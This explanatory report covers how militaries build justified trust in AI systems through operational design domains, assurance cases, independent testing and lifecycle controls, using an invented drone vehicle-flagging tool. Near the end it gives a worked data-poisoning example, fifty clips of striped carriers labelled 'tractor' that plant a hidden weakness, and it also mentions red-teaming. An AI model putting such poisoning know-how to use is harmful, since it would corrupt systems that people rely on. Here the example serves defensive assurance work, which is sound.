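# Building justified trust in military AI systems: transparency, lifecycle assurance and context-specific safety policy

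## What is justified trust in a military AI system, and who needs it?

Justified trust in a military AI system is a willingness to rely on it, based on evidence that it deserves that reliance for a particular use. Armed forces now use AI for tasks as different as personnel administration and missile defence. The people accountable for the results can seldom follow how a trained model produces its output, so they need other grounds for deciding whether to rely on it.

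Official documents use the terms "AI-enabled system" and "use case". An AI-enabled system is a tool, platform or weapon in which an AI component does part of the work, and a use case is a specific purpose and setting. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report from the audit office of the US Congress, the US Department of Defense had counted 378 use cases by February 2026. An executive order of September 2025 made "Department of War" a secondary title for the department, and current documents use both names.

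In a hypothetical example, an army flies drones along a border, and software draws boxes around objects in the video that resemble military vehicles and gives each one a score. An analyst uses the boxes and scores to decide what to report. The software can miss a tank under a net or flag a farmer's tractor. The closest real equivalent is Maven, a US project dating from 2017 that, according to GAO, identifies objects in imagery and video and points analysts to unusual activity. Both are decision-support systems, in which the software informs or recommends and a person formally decides.

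### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

In everyday speech, people confuse trust, reliance and trustworthiness. Trust is an attitude a person holds, reliance is something the person does, and trustworthiness is a property of the system that does not depend on how anyone feels about it.

The first distinction, between trust and reliance, comes from research on autopilots and factory controls. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Beliefs about the machine shape this attitude, and the attitude shapes the person's intention to rely on the machine, but other factors also affect whether they do. An analyst may trust the vehicle-flagging tool but have no time to switch it on, or distrust it but follow it anyway because there is more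 video than one person can watch. Logs of how often people accept the tool's flags therefore measure reliance and provide little evidence of trust.

Another research tradition defines trust as the willingness to make oneself vulnerable, which is closer to how defence ministries use the word. The paper *Trust Us* compares the most-cited definition from each tradition and connects them by arguing that a person's willingness depends on how they weigh their attitude toward the system against the perceived risk. An analyst might use a tool to count traffic on a road but refuse to use it to nominate a target, even though their opinion of the tool is the same in both cases.

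For trustworthiness the most useful definition is the one by Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, written at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the US government. A system is trustworthy to the extent that it meets three conditions:

1. When people employ it correctly, it dependably does its job well.
2. When people employ it correctly, it dependably does nothing undesirable.
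3. When paired with the people it is meant for, it dependably gets employed correctly.

The last condition is easy to forget. Tate gives the example of software for reading medical images. It helped doctors find cancers in controlled experiments, but in ordinary clinics it raised costs without raising detection rates. By this standard, a tool that flags vehicles is untrustworthy, even with excellent laboratory scores, if it produces so many boxes that tired analysts click through them without checking.

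People can trust a system more or less than it deserves. In the 2003 Iraq war, US crews operating Patriot, a missile-defence system with an autonomous mode, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18C, killing three airmen. Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, report that the crews had time to examine the radar tracks and stop both engagements, but that their training had taught them to trust the system rather than question it. Too much trust was only one cause. The Royal Air Force inquiry into the Tornado's loss also blamed the way Patriot classified targets, the rules for firing, and the aircraft's failure to broadcast its identity, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*.

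Too little trust causes less visible damage than too much, so it leaves less of a record. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* mentions trials by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which a fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help. The pilot trusted the assistant too little only if it would have helped, and switching it off left no evidence either way. The state between these errors is usually called calibrated trust, meaning that an operator's trust matches what the system can do in the current conditions.

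### The conditions a system is good for

Tate's first two conditions assume that the system is employed correctly. For an AI component, much of that means staying inside its operational design domain, the conditions in which its makers designed it to work and have shown that it does. For the vehicle-flagging tool, the domain might be daylight, dry open farmland, one model of camera, a slanting view from a certain range of heights, and the forty vehicle types in the training pictures. The domain also includes the task, so evidence that the tool draws an analyst's eye to vehicles does not show that it can identify whose vehicles they are. Snow, a thermal camera or a city street takes the tool outside its domain, but it may keep displaying boxes and scores with no sign on the screen that anything has changed.

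An experimental US Air Force targeting program failed in this way in 2021. Its training data showed a single ground-launched missile from an oblique angle, but testers then tested it on several missiles seen from almost directly overhead. In HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting*, Major General Daniel Simpson says the program was right about 25 per cent of the time, while its confidence score was 90 per cent. He thought the misplaced confidence more worrying than the errors. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the Defense One report of his remarks, calls the change of conditions "a subtle tweak". The figures rest on his spoken account, but the mechanism is familiar, and it means an operator cannot use the tool's own score to tell whether it is operating outside its domain.

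A claim that a system "finds nine armoured vehicles in ten" is incomplete without details of where, when and with which camera. Britain has written this into policy. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) states that staff may need to know a system's "correct environment for use", including when they should not use it. The ministry's later directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, requires systems to perform reliably within their operational design domain and to be monitored continuously, according to *Implementing dependable AI in defence*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon.

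Developers can document a tool's intended domain without knowing exactly where it stops working. *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, a chapter of the 2021 final report of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, warns that current systems are brittle near the limits of their competence and that those limits are hard to predict. Developers of the vehicle-flagging tool may list "dry farmland" and discover only later that low winter sun halves its accuracy. The commission wanted documentation to state when a change of setting requires retesting. If an army moves the tool from the border to a town, that is a new use case and needs its own evidence.

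### Who has to trust, and what they need to know

"Can we trust it?" has no single answer, because the people who ask it face different decisions. Tate makes this point against a well-known recommendation that testing should "build trust" with commanders and operators alike. A commander needs grounds to authorise the system. An operator needs to rely on it appropriately, and that depends on the screen layout, training and familiarity as well as on test results. Applied to the vehicle-flagging tool, the differences look like this:

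| Who | Decision | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Whether to act on this flag | What the tool can spot, in which conditions it fails, and how a failure looks on screen |
| Commander | Whether to use the tool on this mission | How analysts and tool perform together in the conditions expected, and what an error would cost |
| Risk owner | Whether to accept, by name, the risk that remains after controls | The evidence behind each claim, the known ways of failing, and whether the controls work |
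| Legislature | Whether to fund and permit it | Whether it works, who answers for errors, and whether the ministry can catch and fix flaws |
| Public | Whether to consent to its use | What the tool is for, within which legal and ethical limits, and with what redress |
| Ally | Whether to share data or act on its flags | How the owner tested it, and whether its use fits the ally's own law |
| Supplier | Whether to build and sell it | How the ministry will use it, and who bears liability |

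More detail about an AI system does not help everyone who needs to trust it. Razin and Alexander note that engineers testing a system in development need to examine its algorithm in depth, whereas an operator mainly needs to know what the system is designed to do and when to expect it to do so. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, adds that users care less about tests in curated conditions than about performance in the field and what happens if the system degrades. For weapons and other high-consequence systems, the same study expects the officials who approve deployment to look at boundary conditions and possible consequences.

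The risk owner is the most exposed. The UK Ministry of Defence does not allow deployment without clear lines of responsibility, and it tells the designated duty holder to refuse that responsibility unless satisfied that they can exercise control in proportion to the risks. A duty holder who cannot get evidence of that control therefore has official grounds to refuse.

Militaries and their suppliers need to trust each other. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024) says that the ministry needs assurance about vendors' technology, and that its access to AI depends on companies and universities trusting it to be a responsible steward. A government can also trust an ally's AI system without trusting the ally. Marijan (2025), in *Trust by Design?*, distinguishes trust in systems from trust between states, which is the expectation that another state will use AI responsibly and predictably.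 For example, a rival that learned how accurate the vehicle-flagging tool was might well become more alarmed.

An argument can also persuade an audience when it shouldn't. When American Airlines brought the Boeing 737 Max back into service, it publicised that the captain's wife and the first officer's mother were on the first flight. Tate uses the case as an example of an argument that appeals to the public's psychology but would have meant nothing to a regulator. A defence ministry could win public acceptance in a similar way, but that acceptance would not be justified trust.

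### Where the phrase came from

"Justified confidence" came into US defence writing from engineering. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence took it from an international standard on systems and software, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1, which defines assurance as grounds for justified confidence. Under the standard, the more someone depends on a system, the stronger those grounds must be. The commission therefore asked anyone who fields AI how much confidence in the machine is enough in the given circumstances. In April 2021, Tate wrote that a system is assured when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence to authorise its use in specified contexts. They get that confidence from an assurance case, a structured argument from evidence.

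Justified confidence was the theme of a three-day workshop for the US Army in September 2022, recorded in the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023). Jennie Hwang, who co-chaired the planning committee, observed that "confidence" sounds like an intangible feeling and tried to break it down into software, hardware, data, computing, communication and human integration. Heather Frase, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explained why it is harder to establish confidence in AI products than in older equipment. Testers decide what to test in radar by drawing on some 80 years of small changes, tests and operators' experience, but AI has almost no such history.

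The Air Force study drew a similar contrast with aircraft. Crews start out trusting a new aircraft because aircraft have had 70 years of disciplined flight testing, and they tend to treat trust as a yes-or-no question. The National Academies committee expected confidence in AI to build with use, to vary with the task, and never to be complete. It recommended that the Air Force adopt Tate's definitions.

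The UK Ministry of Defence uses the term "justified trust". The implementation section of its 2022 policy, headed "building justified trust", sets three requirements. The approach must be outward-facing, with transparency and openness to challenge. It must also cover a system's whole life and be specific to context, because uses vary too widely for uniform rules.

These ideas developed alongside official lists of ethical principles. The US Department of Defense adopted five in February 2020, requiring its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The six in NATO's 2021 AI strategy are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Britain's five, from 2022, are human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. All three lists include reliability,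 but none specifies how reliable a system must be, so the principles cannot replace evidence about a particular tool.

### Whose trust comes first

People who agree on the definitions still disagree about where to begin. Some start with willingness to use the tool, because even an accurate vehicle-flagging tool protects nobody if analysts ignore it. Tate quotes a summary of this view from earlier research, "No trust, no use". *Trust in AI*, by Christina Balis and Paul O'Neill of the British defence think tank RUSI, treats trust among operators, commanders, political leaders and the public as essential for adopting AI in military decisions. They argue that technical reliability alone cannot secure this trust, and that armed forces must also change their training, command structures and headquarters. US policy leans the same way. According to GAO, the department's 2022 plan for responsible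 AI presents trust as a way to overcome hesitancy and so speed adoption, and a January 2026 strategy puts even more weight on speed.

Tate starts from independent evidence and rejects the common advice to "build in" trust through design. He compares the present to the early days of civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it could bear. Razin and Alexander note that vendors generally gain by maximising trust, whether or not the product merits it. They also cite research in which appearing transparent raised users' trust, whether or not the transparency was real. If users' willingness to trust a system is that easy to produce, it is a poor target.

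The adoption camp can fairly reply that some of the evidence exists only once people use the tool. For example, the only way to learn how analysts behave with the vehicle-flagging tool after a month of night shifts is to give it to them for a month. The Air Force committee accepted this and endorsed "field to learn", provided that a qualified team had rigorously tested the system first. That order seems right, because supervised use can supply the evidence needed for Tate's third condition, but operators' enthusiasm is little evidence that the first two are met, as the Patriot crews' confidence showed.

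Critical scholars object to discussing military AI in terms of trust at all. *Trusting technology to wage war* (2024), a study of American, British and Australian defence documents, argues that the language of trust eases the adoption of military AI and pushes aside the political questions of where, when, against whom and for what purpose it is used. It quotes an Australian naval strategy which states that "Navy will develop trusted autonomous capabilities", and so seems to take trust for granted. It also quotes a British strategy in which the immediate challenge is to ensure that ethical issues and questions of trust "do not impede" legitimate development. The study concentrated on documents that use the word "trust" prominently, and it leaves open whether the language has changed any decision. The documents also give some attention to purpose, since the UK Ministry of Defence concedes that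 using a system may be unethical where harm to people outweighs the benefit.

The objection is still right that testing leaves a real gap. Thorough testing can establish how often the vehicle-flagging tool mistakes a tractor for an armoured carrier, but not whether the drones should be over that border at all or what should happen to the people in the vehicles. A legislature or a public asked to trust the system may reasonably want those answers first.

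## How does test evidence become a case for using a system?

After a government decides to fly drones over the border, someone still has to show that the vehicle-flagging tool is good enough to use there. A test score describes how the tool performed on recorded clips, but a commander needs to know how it will perform on next month's flights. An assurance case is meant to connect the test results to that future performance.

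The idea comes from safety engineering, where it is usually called a "safety case". The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, guidance from the regulator of British military aircraft, describes how it spread. Until 1974, British regulators mostly wrote detailed rules for each industry after accidents showed what could go wrong, and the rules could not keep up with new technology. The Health and Safety at Work Act set goals instead. After fires destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, killing 167 people, new regulations required offshore operators to make their own case for safety.

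Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a short guide from the UK Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, points out that AI lacks the recognised good practice that traditional assurance relies on, so developers have to make a separate case for each system.

### Claims, argument and evidence

The manual takes its account of a safety case from Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York. A safety case has claims, evidence, and an argument explaining why the evidence supports the claims. People tend to neglect the argument and supply only test reports, leaving the reader to work out what the reports prove.

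In one of the manual's examples, the claim that an aircrew is competent is supported by three smaller claims: the crew has qualified for the task, has flown recently enough, and passes regular assessments. Logbooks are evidence of recent flying only if supervisors check them every month, so the case should also include proof of those checks.

The argument is harder to make for machine learning than for ordinary software, where engineers can trace a requirement to particular pieces of code and test each piece. JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence directive, acknowledges that machine learning often breaks this link between requirement and code. Dstl explains that the training data partly take the place of written requirements. No single line of code recognises an armoured carrier, so the writers of the case have to argue from samples of the tool's behaviour.

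### A small case for the vehicle-flagging tool

The case starts with its top claim. The Military Aviation Authority warns that a claim such as "acceptably safe for a given operation in a given environment" will almost certainly fail unless its owner defines every term. For the vehicle-flagging tool, the top claim might be that trained analysts using version 4 on daylight video of dry, open farmland from one camera model will find more military vehicles than they would without it, at a risk the army accepts.

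Five sub-claims could support it. All the results here are invented.

| Sub-claim | Evidence it needs | What the army has |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: the tool flags at least 90 per cent of clips that show a military vehicle | Clips that played no part in training, scored by a separate team, covering all forty vehicle types | The tool flagged 450 of 500 such clips |
| False alarms: at least nine flags in ten are correct | Ordinary farm traffic, in the proportions found on the border | On 1,000 clips the tool raised 465 flags, 450 of them correct |
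| Outside the domain: when conditions change, analysts find out and stop relying on the tool | Trials in snow, at dusk and with other cameras, plus a clear order on what to do | The on-screen warning worked for snow and other cameras; nobody tried dusk |
| Deception: an enemy cannot easily fool the tool | A team that tries to fool it with nets, decoys and painted patterns, and records of where the training data came from | Nets hid half the vehicles; the data records are complete |
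| Operator use: analysts report more accurately with the tool than without it | Analysts working full shifts on realistic video, with and without the tool | Analysts did better with the tool on the same 1,000 clips |

Several of these demands match British policy. JSP 936 requires developers to keep training, test and verification data separate, and to have a separate team use the verification data. Developers must also show that the system behaves safely when inputs fall outside the operational design domain. As for deception, Dstl recommends "red teams" that try to break a system. It also warns that an adversary who alters a small part of the training data can plant a hidden weakness, which is why the case needs records of where the data came from.

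Someone now has to argue that the tests represent conditions in the field. According to Dstl, the number of correct answers on a test set gives confidence only about performance on that set. JSP 936 requires an analysis of every difference between the test setting and the operational one. For the vehicle-flagging tool, that means comparing seasons, heights, cameras, vehicles and traffic. The list would be far longer for an AI agent, because it acts over many steps.

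In this case the argument fails at the false-alarm claim, even if 1,000 clips are enough. Half of the test clips showed a military vehicle, but suppose that only 20 in every 10,000 clips from the border do. If the tool performs as it did in the test, it will correctly flag 90 per cent of those 20 clips, or 18, and wrongly flag 3 per cent of the other 9,980, or about 299. About 6 per cent of its flags would then be correct, compared with 97 per cent in the test, only because military vehicles are rarer on the border.

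The failure also weakens the claim about operators, because the analysts' trial used the same clips. Those analysts learned that a flag nearly always meant a vehicle, so their results are little evidence of how they would behave after seventeen false flags for every true one. A written structure is useful here because, as the Military Aviation Authority notes, its owner can trace the full effect of a weak piece of evidence.

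The supplier would have to cut the false-alarm rate about 150-fold for nine in ten flags to be correct on the border. The army could instead make a smaller claim, that the tool reduces 10,000 clips to about 317 for an analyst to check, including 18 of the 20 that matter. That might be well worth having, but a new trial would need to test whether analysts still notice those 18 among hundreds of false flags. The army should change the claim only if it can use the tool as a filter. Otherwise it is writing what Kelly calls an "apologetic" safety case, assembled from whatever evidence happens to exist.

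The case also lists the other gaps, each with a control and a person responsible for it. Until someone has tested the tool at dusk, analysts might switch it off an hour before sunset each day. They might also search likely hiding places without it, because nets defeat it. The risk that remains with these controls in place is the residual risk, which the risk owner has to accept or refuse.

### Who writes it, who challenges it and who decides

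In British military aviation, the official accountable for a programme starts the safety case while the aircraft is still in development. Once the aircraft is in service, the case belongs to an operating duty holder, a named person in the command structure who answers for the risk to life. The manual calls for designers, operators and maintainers to build the argument together, and says that an expert in diagram software working alone will never produce as robust a case.

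The duty holder then decides whether the remaining risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. Because the ministry both creates the risk and regulates it, it keeps the regulator organisationally separate so that no single part of the ministry both prepares the argument and declares it acceptable. In civil aviation, by contrast, manufacturers, maintenance firms and airlines each make their own argument. According to the manual, this is workable because airlines fly in stable, well-understood conditions, while armed forces often do not.

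JSP 936 makes risk owners responsible for judging, throughout an AI system's life, whether the evidence is adequate. For the vehicle-flagging tool, the programme team could sensibly write the case with the supplier and some working analysts. Testers who report outside the programme team would challenge the case using their own border video. The duty holder would decide whether to field the tool.

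### The American proposal and the British rule

The US Department of Defense already reviews systems for performance, safety, cybersecurity and ethics, but separate offices do these reviews and use different terms. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the reviews can miss a flaw. For example, a security team checks a robot's software for familiar weaknesses and a safety board confirms that its mechanical parts are reliable, but neither asks whether a doctored image could make the robot swerve.

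Their remedy, from staff of the department's AI office and two research organisations, is a single top claim for every system: within a defined scope and throughout its life, it will do what its owners intend "without introducing unacceptable risks". The work has three phases:

1. **Prepare.** Developers describe the need, the system and its foreseeable misuse. They break the top claim into sub-claims, and settle in advance what evidence will count and how people will review and accept the case.
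2. **Establish.** They test, fix what they find, check that the fixes worked, and add the results to the case. They then obtain a review and, finally, acceptance.
3. **Maintain.** After fielding, they monitor the system, record changes and incidents, and reassess it at intervals or when something important changes.

Developers can use existing safety and security documents as evidence, so they should not have to run the same test for several offices. The framework is also meant to speed up fielding, mainly by making the requirements clear at the start. Its most useful feature is probably that it sets out in advance what evidence is needed, which makes it harder to lower a standard after a disappointing result.

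The framework leaves its users to decide what level of performance or risk is acceptable and, because it assigns no roles, who may field a system. It counts a system as "assured" once the relevant stakeholders have enough confidence and have accepted the case. Developers must repeat the second phase until they obtain that acceptance, and the framework has no step for a system that should be abandoned. Kapusta and colleagues acknowledge that programmes will need more detail before they can apply the process.

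Vague requirements and unpredictable behaviour can make the assurance process unreliable, and the directive JSP 936 rules out using AI where this creates too much risk. Its central rule is that the level of confidence in a system "must be commensurate with the reliance placed upon it".

Under this rule, the same test results can be enough for one way of using a tool and too little for another. If analysts still watch all the video and use the tool as a second check, they may notice a vehicle it misses, so modest evidence is enough. If they watch only the flagged clips, nobody will see that vehicle, and the army needs much stronger evidence about what the tool misses. A unit can shift from the first arrangement to the second just by losing staff, even if the software stays the same.

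The rule does not set how much evidence is enough. The MOD declines to give a scale of dependability, and Dstl called the question unanswered in 2021. The directive's cover note describes its contents as in many ways an "ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development.

### "No worse than what it replaces"

Comparing the AI with the people or equipment it replaces is one way to avoid setting an absolute standard. JSP 936 allows this argument. In the directive's example, software that takes over route planning from people should carry no greater risk of failure than when people planned the routes. The comparison is appealing because analysts miss vehicles too, and demanding perfection from the tool could leave the army with something worse.

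Comparing a new system with the method it replaces works best when the task stays the same and someone has measured how well the old method performed. Without that measurement, the army has test results for the new tool but can only guess how well its own staff did the task.

Even an accurate average can be a poor guide to how a tool will perform against an enemy. Suppose analysts alone miss 15 vehicles in 100, and analysts with the tool miss 10. The misses by analysts alone are scattered, because different people get tired at different moments, but the tool's misses are mostly vehicles under nets. An enemy who discovers this will put every vehicle under a net, and the average of 10 will no longer predict how many vehicles are missed.

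Risk also depends on how much a system is used. Dstl distinguishes the risk of a single system from total exposure, which grows with the number of systems and the time they spend in operation. If the tool halves the number of false reports per hour of video but lets the army examine five times as many hours, the army will get two and a half times as many false reports.

The old method may also have had benefits that nobody recorded. An analyst who watches a whole video may notice families walking along the road, which a vehicle detector would ignore. Comparing the two also means assuming that the old risk was acceptable, though people may only have been used to it.

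### Nimrod and the paperwork objection

The main objection to assurance cases is that people write them to confirm a decision they have already made. The best-known British evidence is the loss of Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft that caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006. All 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), barrister Charles Haddon-Cave's independent inquiry into the wider causes, concludes in its executive summary that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss (reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*).

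BAE Systems, a ministry project team and the technology company QinetiQ worked on the Nimrod safety case between 2001 and 2005. According to the Review, BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", and deliberately did not disclose how many at the handover. One of those hazards was a fire started by the hot-air duct that later ignited XV230. The project team went on to class that hazard as tolerable. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave found that behind these failures was a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

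People who flew or repaired the aircraft could have corrected some of the errors. The Military Aviation Authority lists several. The writers said the zone where the fire began had fire detection and suppression, though it had neither. They thought the duct was hot only during engine start, though crews used it throughout flight. They put the likelihood of a fuel coupling leak at one in a million flying hours, but by 2006 the operational aircraft were having about one leak a fortnight.

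Work on the Nimrod's safety case began unusually late, more than thirty years after the aircraft entered service, when the writers had little chance of changing the design. AI systems can end up in the same position, because JSP 936 applies, as far as possible, to AI tools that were already in use when it was published. A team writing a case for a popular tool could easily decide that it is safe anyway.

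The complaint also extends well beyond one aircraft. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls that witnesses at an inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had made similar criticisms years earlier. They described consultants writing cases that staff could not use, and auditors following paper trails without checking what happened on the ground. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) still recommended that safety cases return to being documents for the people who manage the risk, "not a paper exercise for regulatory approval". Sujan and colleagues (2016) cite studies suggesting a lack of evidence that safety cases work as a tool for regulators. This is awkward for a method that requires evidence, although it is a weaker finding than evidence that safety cases fail.

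### Repairs

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, and in his speech he calls them invaluable when used properly. He recommended bringing the work in-house, shortening the documents, and giving front-line operators and maintainers a major role. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming a system was safe, but the regulator's manual still uses the old name. In his statement *Nimrod Review* (2009), he welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations.

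The most common remedy is to have someone independent challenge the case. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, however, so involving a separate company is not enough. Kelly argues that taking a case apart requires a different skill from assembling one, and that organisations often overlook that skill. For the vehicle-flagging tool, a challenger would need the raw clips as well as the summary scores. Someone who saw only "97 per cent of flags correct" could not discover that half the clips contained military vehicles.

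Writers can also put their doubts into the case itself. Haddon-Cave endorses advice from Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid that a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled", not that the system is safe, and should show where more work is needed. A list of the open hazards in the Nimrod case, with the dangerous ones at the top, would have warned the project team that the work was unfinished.

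A further step is to argue for the opposite conclusion. Haddon-Cave complained that safety cases set out to show that a platform is safe, when they should examine why it might not be. Dstl similarly says that developers should look for evidence against their system during testing, and that if they find none, they "probably haven't looked hard enough". A reviewer could write a short rival case arguing that analysts will find fewer vehicles with the vehicle-flagging tool than without it. The false flags, the nets and the untested hour before dark would all support that claim, and the programme team would have to answer each point with evidence.

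Such a review takes time and skilled people, and it too can become a formality if everyone knows that the tool will enter service regardless. It is most likely to change something if it starts early. Kelly recommends beginning the safety case during design for the same reason. Engineers can still act on bad news then, whereas later the options are an expensive redesign, limits on use, or an apologetic case.

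## What has to be checked between the first requirement and retirement?

An assurance case covers one version of a system, used in one way under stated conditions. The software, the conditions and the way people work will all change while an army owns the vehicle-flagging tool, so the army's staff have to keep collecting evidence from the first written requirement until the last unit switches the tool off.

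The MOD's directive JSP 936 does not impose a single lifecycle, because one that suits an office program may not suit a robot, but it does describe a loop for machine learning. Developers apply data to a learning algorithm to produce a model, verify the model, release it, monitor it, and collect new data for the next round. Teams that speed up this loop by writing the next release while still testing the last one tend to build up "technical debt", a gradual loss of design quality that becomes harder and more expensive to repair.

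For the vehicle-flagging tool, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | What goes in | What people check | Record | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The army's need, expected conditions, known hazards | Whether AI suits the job and whether anyone could test each requirement | Requirements, each with a planned test | One accuracy figure with no conditions attached |
| Data | Video, labels, records of origin | Whether the data match the task and the place | Data card and version history | Near-identical clips in the training and test sets |
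| Model development | Training data and a learning algorithm | Whether the model has learned the task or memorised its clips | Model card | Developers tune the model to the test |
| Verification and validation | The finished model and withheld clips | Performance across the domain, at its edges and beyond them | Test reports tied to one version | Testers stay with easy conditions |
| Integration and handover | Model, drone, screens, trained analysts | Differences between test and field equipment, and who accepts the risk | System card and signed acceptance | The new unit gets the software without the warnings |
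| Use | Live video and analysts' reports | Whether conditions and performance stay within limits | Monitoring logs and incident reports | Nobody sees what the tool misses |
| Update | New data or new equipment | The new behaviour and everything the old version could do | New test results and revised cards | A steady average hides a loss |
| Retirement | A reason to stop | Whether every copy is off and analysts can work without it | Archive and disposal record | Units keep using an unsupported tool |

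A data card explains where a dataset came from, how people labelled it and what it is for. A model card gives a model's intended use, its limits and its test results in different conditions, and a system card covers the wider system and its risks. The Defence AI Centre, part of the British Ministry of Defence, provides model-card templates in its *AI Practitioner's Handbook* (2026). In *AI and Defence*, a law firm's guide to the handbook, Whittaker says that teams should keep the cards up to date and treat assurance as a cycle. The handbook also sets out the evidence needed at each stage and who a team should escalate problems to. Its part on law and ethics was unfinished when Whittaker wrote.

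### Why a requirement no longer leads to a line of code

In ordinary software, engineers break each system requirement into statements of what the software should do and then how it will do it, and from these they write code and tests. They can follow this chain in both directions. If the vehicle-flagging tool must timestamp every flag, an auditor can find the code that does so, and a tester who sees a wrong timestamp can find the requirement it breaks.

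The requirement to flag armoured carriers has no such chain. The model learns from examples to recognise one and stores the result as numbers called parameters. A computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, according to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), and they generally have no straightforward meaning that an engineer could check.

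The MOD replaces the missing link with data requirements. Developers must show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the original requirement. That requirement must describe the operating context, including how the training and test data are distributed. It should also state how to demonstrate that the system meets it, and what performance is acceptable in tests and in operation.

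For armoured carriers, a data requirement might specify 300 clips of each type, spread across the seasons, the drone's range of heights, and fields with and without farm traffic. An auditor could then trace the words "dry, open farmland" to a group of training clips, and then to a score on withheld clips of the same kind. This chain is weaker than the old one, because a good score shows that the tool worked on those clips but not why. The ministry acknowledges the added risk and, for major and higher-risk systems, wants a recorded argument for choosing AI over other approaches.

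Developers must also look for hazards that the AI introduces, including failures in its data. If they can find only a dozen clips of one rare carrier, the gap creates a new requirement for the whole system. For example, the analysts' screen might have to list the vehicle types that the tool cannot reliably recognise.

Some requirements are testable in principle but not in practice. The US guidebook recommends that test teams consider whether they could build a workable test programme for each one. A requirement to find any vehicle in any weather would fail that check, but it is easy to rewrite before anyone has collected data. The guidebook also recommends that testers help shape the concept of employment, the plan for how units will use the system. Testers need to know early whether analysts will watch all the video or only the flagged clips, because that determines which errors matter most.

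### Which data, and who may see them

JSP 936 asks for data with four properties:

- **Relevant:** the data suit the intended behaviour within the operational design domain. Film of tanks on a parade ground is little help in finding them in a field.
- **Complete:** they cover the range of inputs the system could meet and take account of how often each occurs. A set filmed only in July leaves out bare trees and low sun.
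- **Balanced:** the model sees enough of each class to learn it, so rare vehicles may need more than their natural share.
- **Accurate:** they reflect the real application closely enough, with similar sensors and correct labels. If the people labelling clips draw loose boxes, the model may learn to recognise the hedge beside the vehicle.

Completeness and balance can conflict. In the invented example, military vehicles appear in only 20 of every 10,000 border clips, so a model would learn little about them from a training set with those proportions. Developers can reasonably train it on a set in which half the clips show military vehicles. But if testers use a set with the same half-and-half split to predict false alarms, they have to adjust the results to the proportions on the border, or they will repeat the mistake that invalidated the false-alarm claim in the assurance case.

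Developers also need to keep sets of data apart. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI-enabled systems, names four sets where the British directive names three, and the names overlap confusingly:

| Purpose | British name | American name |
|---|---|---|
| Teach the model | Training data | Training dataset |
| Adjust the model and judge whether it has learned enough | Test data | Validation dataset |
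| Measure the finished model, with developers and testers using the same data | No separate set | Test dataset |
| Check the model independently | Verification data | Independent test dataset |

A British supplier who reports a good result on "test data" is reporting roughly what an American tester would call a validation score. That score is weak evidence, because the developers used the same data to decide when to stop training. The American manual prohibits testers from sharing their independent data set with developers, and none of its items may appear in any other set. The independent set must include both familiar and new kinds of examples, and allow for faulty inputs.

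Training and verification data can be too similar even when they are in separate files. If developers cut one flight's footage into short clips and randomly assign them to the two sets, the same tank may appear in both, in clips filmed two seconds apart. The model can then score well by memorising the field. The MOD therefore wants developers to collect verification data separately where possible. For the vehicle-flagging tool, that could mean using different flights over different farms.

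Synthetic data, such as computer-generated pictures of vehicles in snow, can fill gaps, but the ministry warns that AI can pick up on different features from those a human notices. If every generated tank has slightly sharper edges than a filmed one, the model may learn to look for sharp edges, even though the pictures look right to a person. Developers should therefore check that training on generated pictures improves results on real film.

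Deliberate tampering is harder to detect. Suppose an attacker with access to the supplier's files adds fifty clips of carriers with a white stripe on the hull and labels them all "tractor". The model learns to classify striped carriers as tractors but performs normally on the rest. Its test scores stay high because testers have no reason to film a striped carrier. Such data poisoning is one reason JSP 936 requires a record of where data came from and what happened to them, from collection until the AI takes them in. The record cannot prove that a clip is free of tampering, but if a source later turns out to be compromised, the army can use the record to find every clip from that source and every model trained on any of them.

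### The edges of the domain

Verification checks whether a system meets its requirements, and validation checks whether it meets the user's need. The vehicle-flagging tool could pass verification by flagging nine vehicles in ten, but fail validation because each flag reaches the analyst ten minutes after the vehicle has gone.

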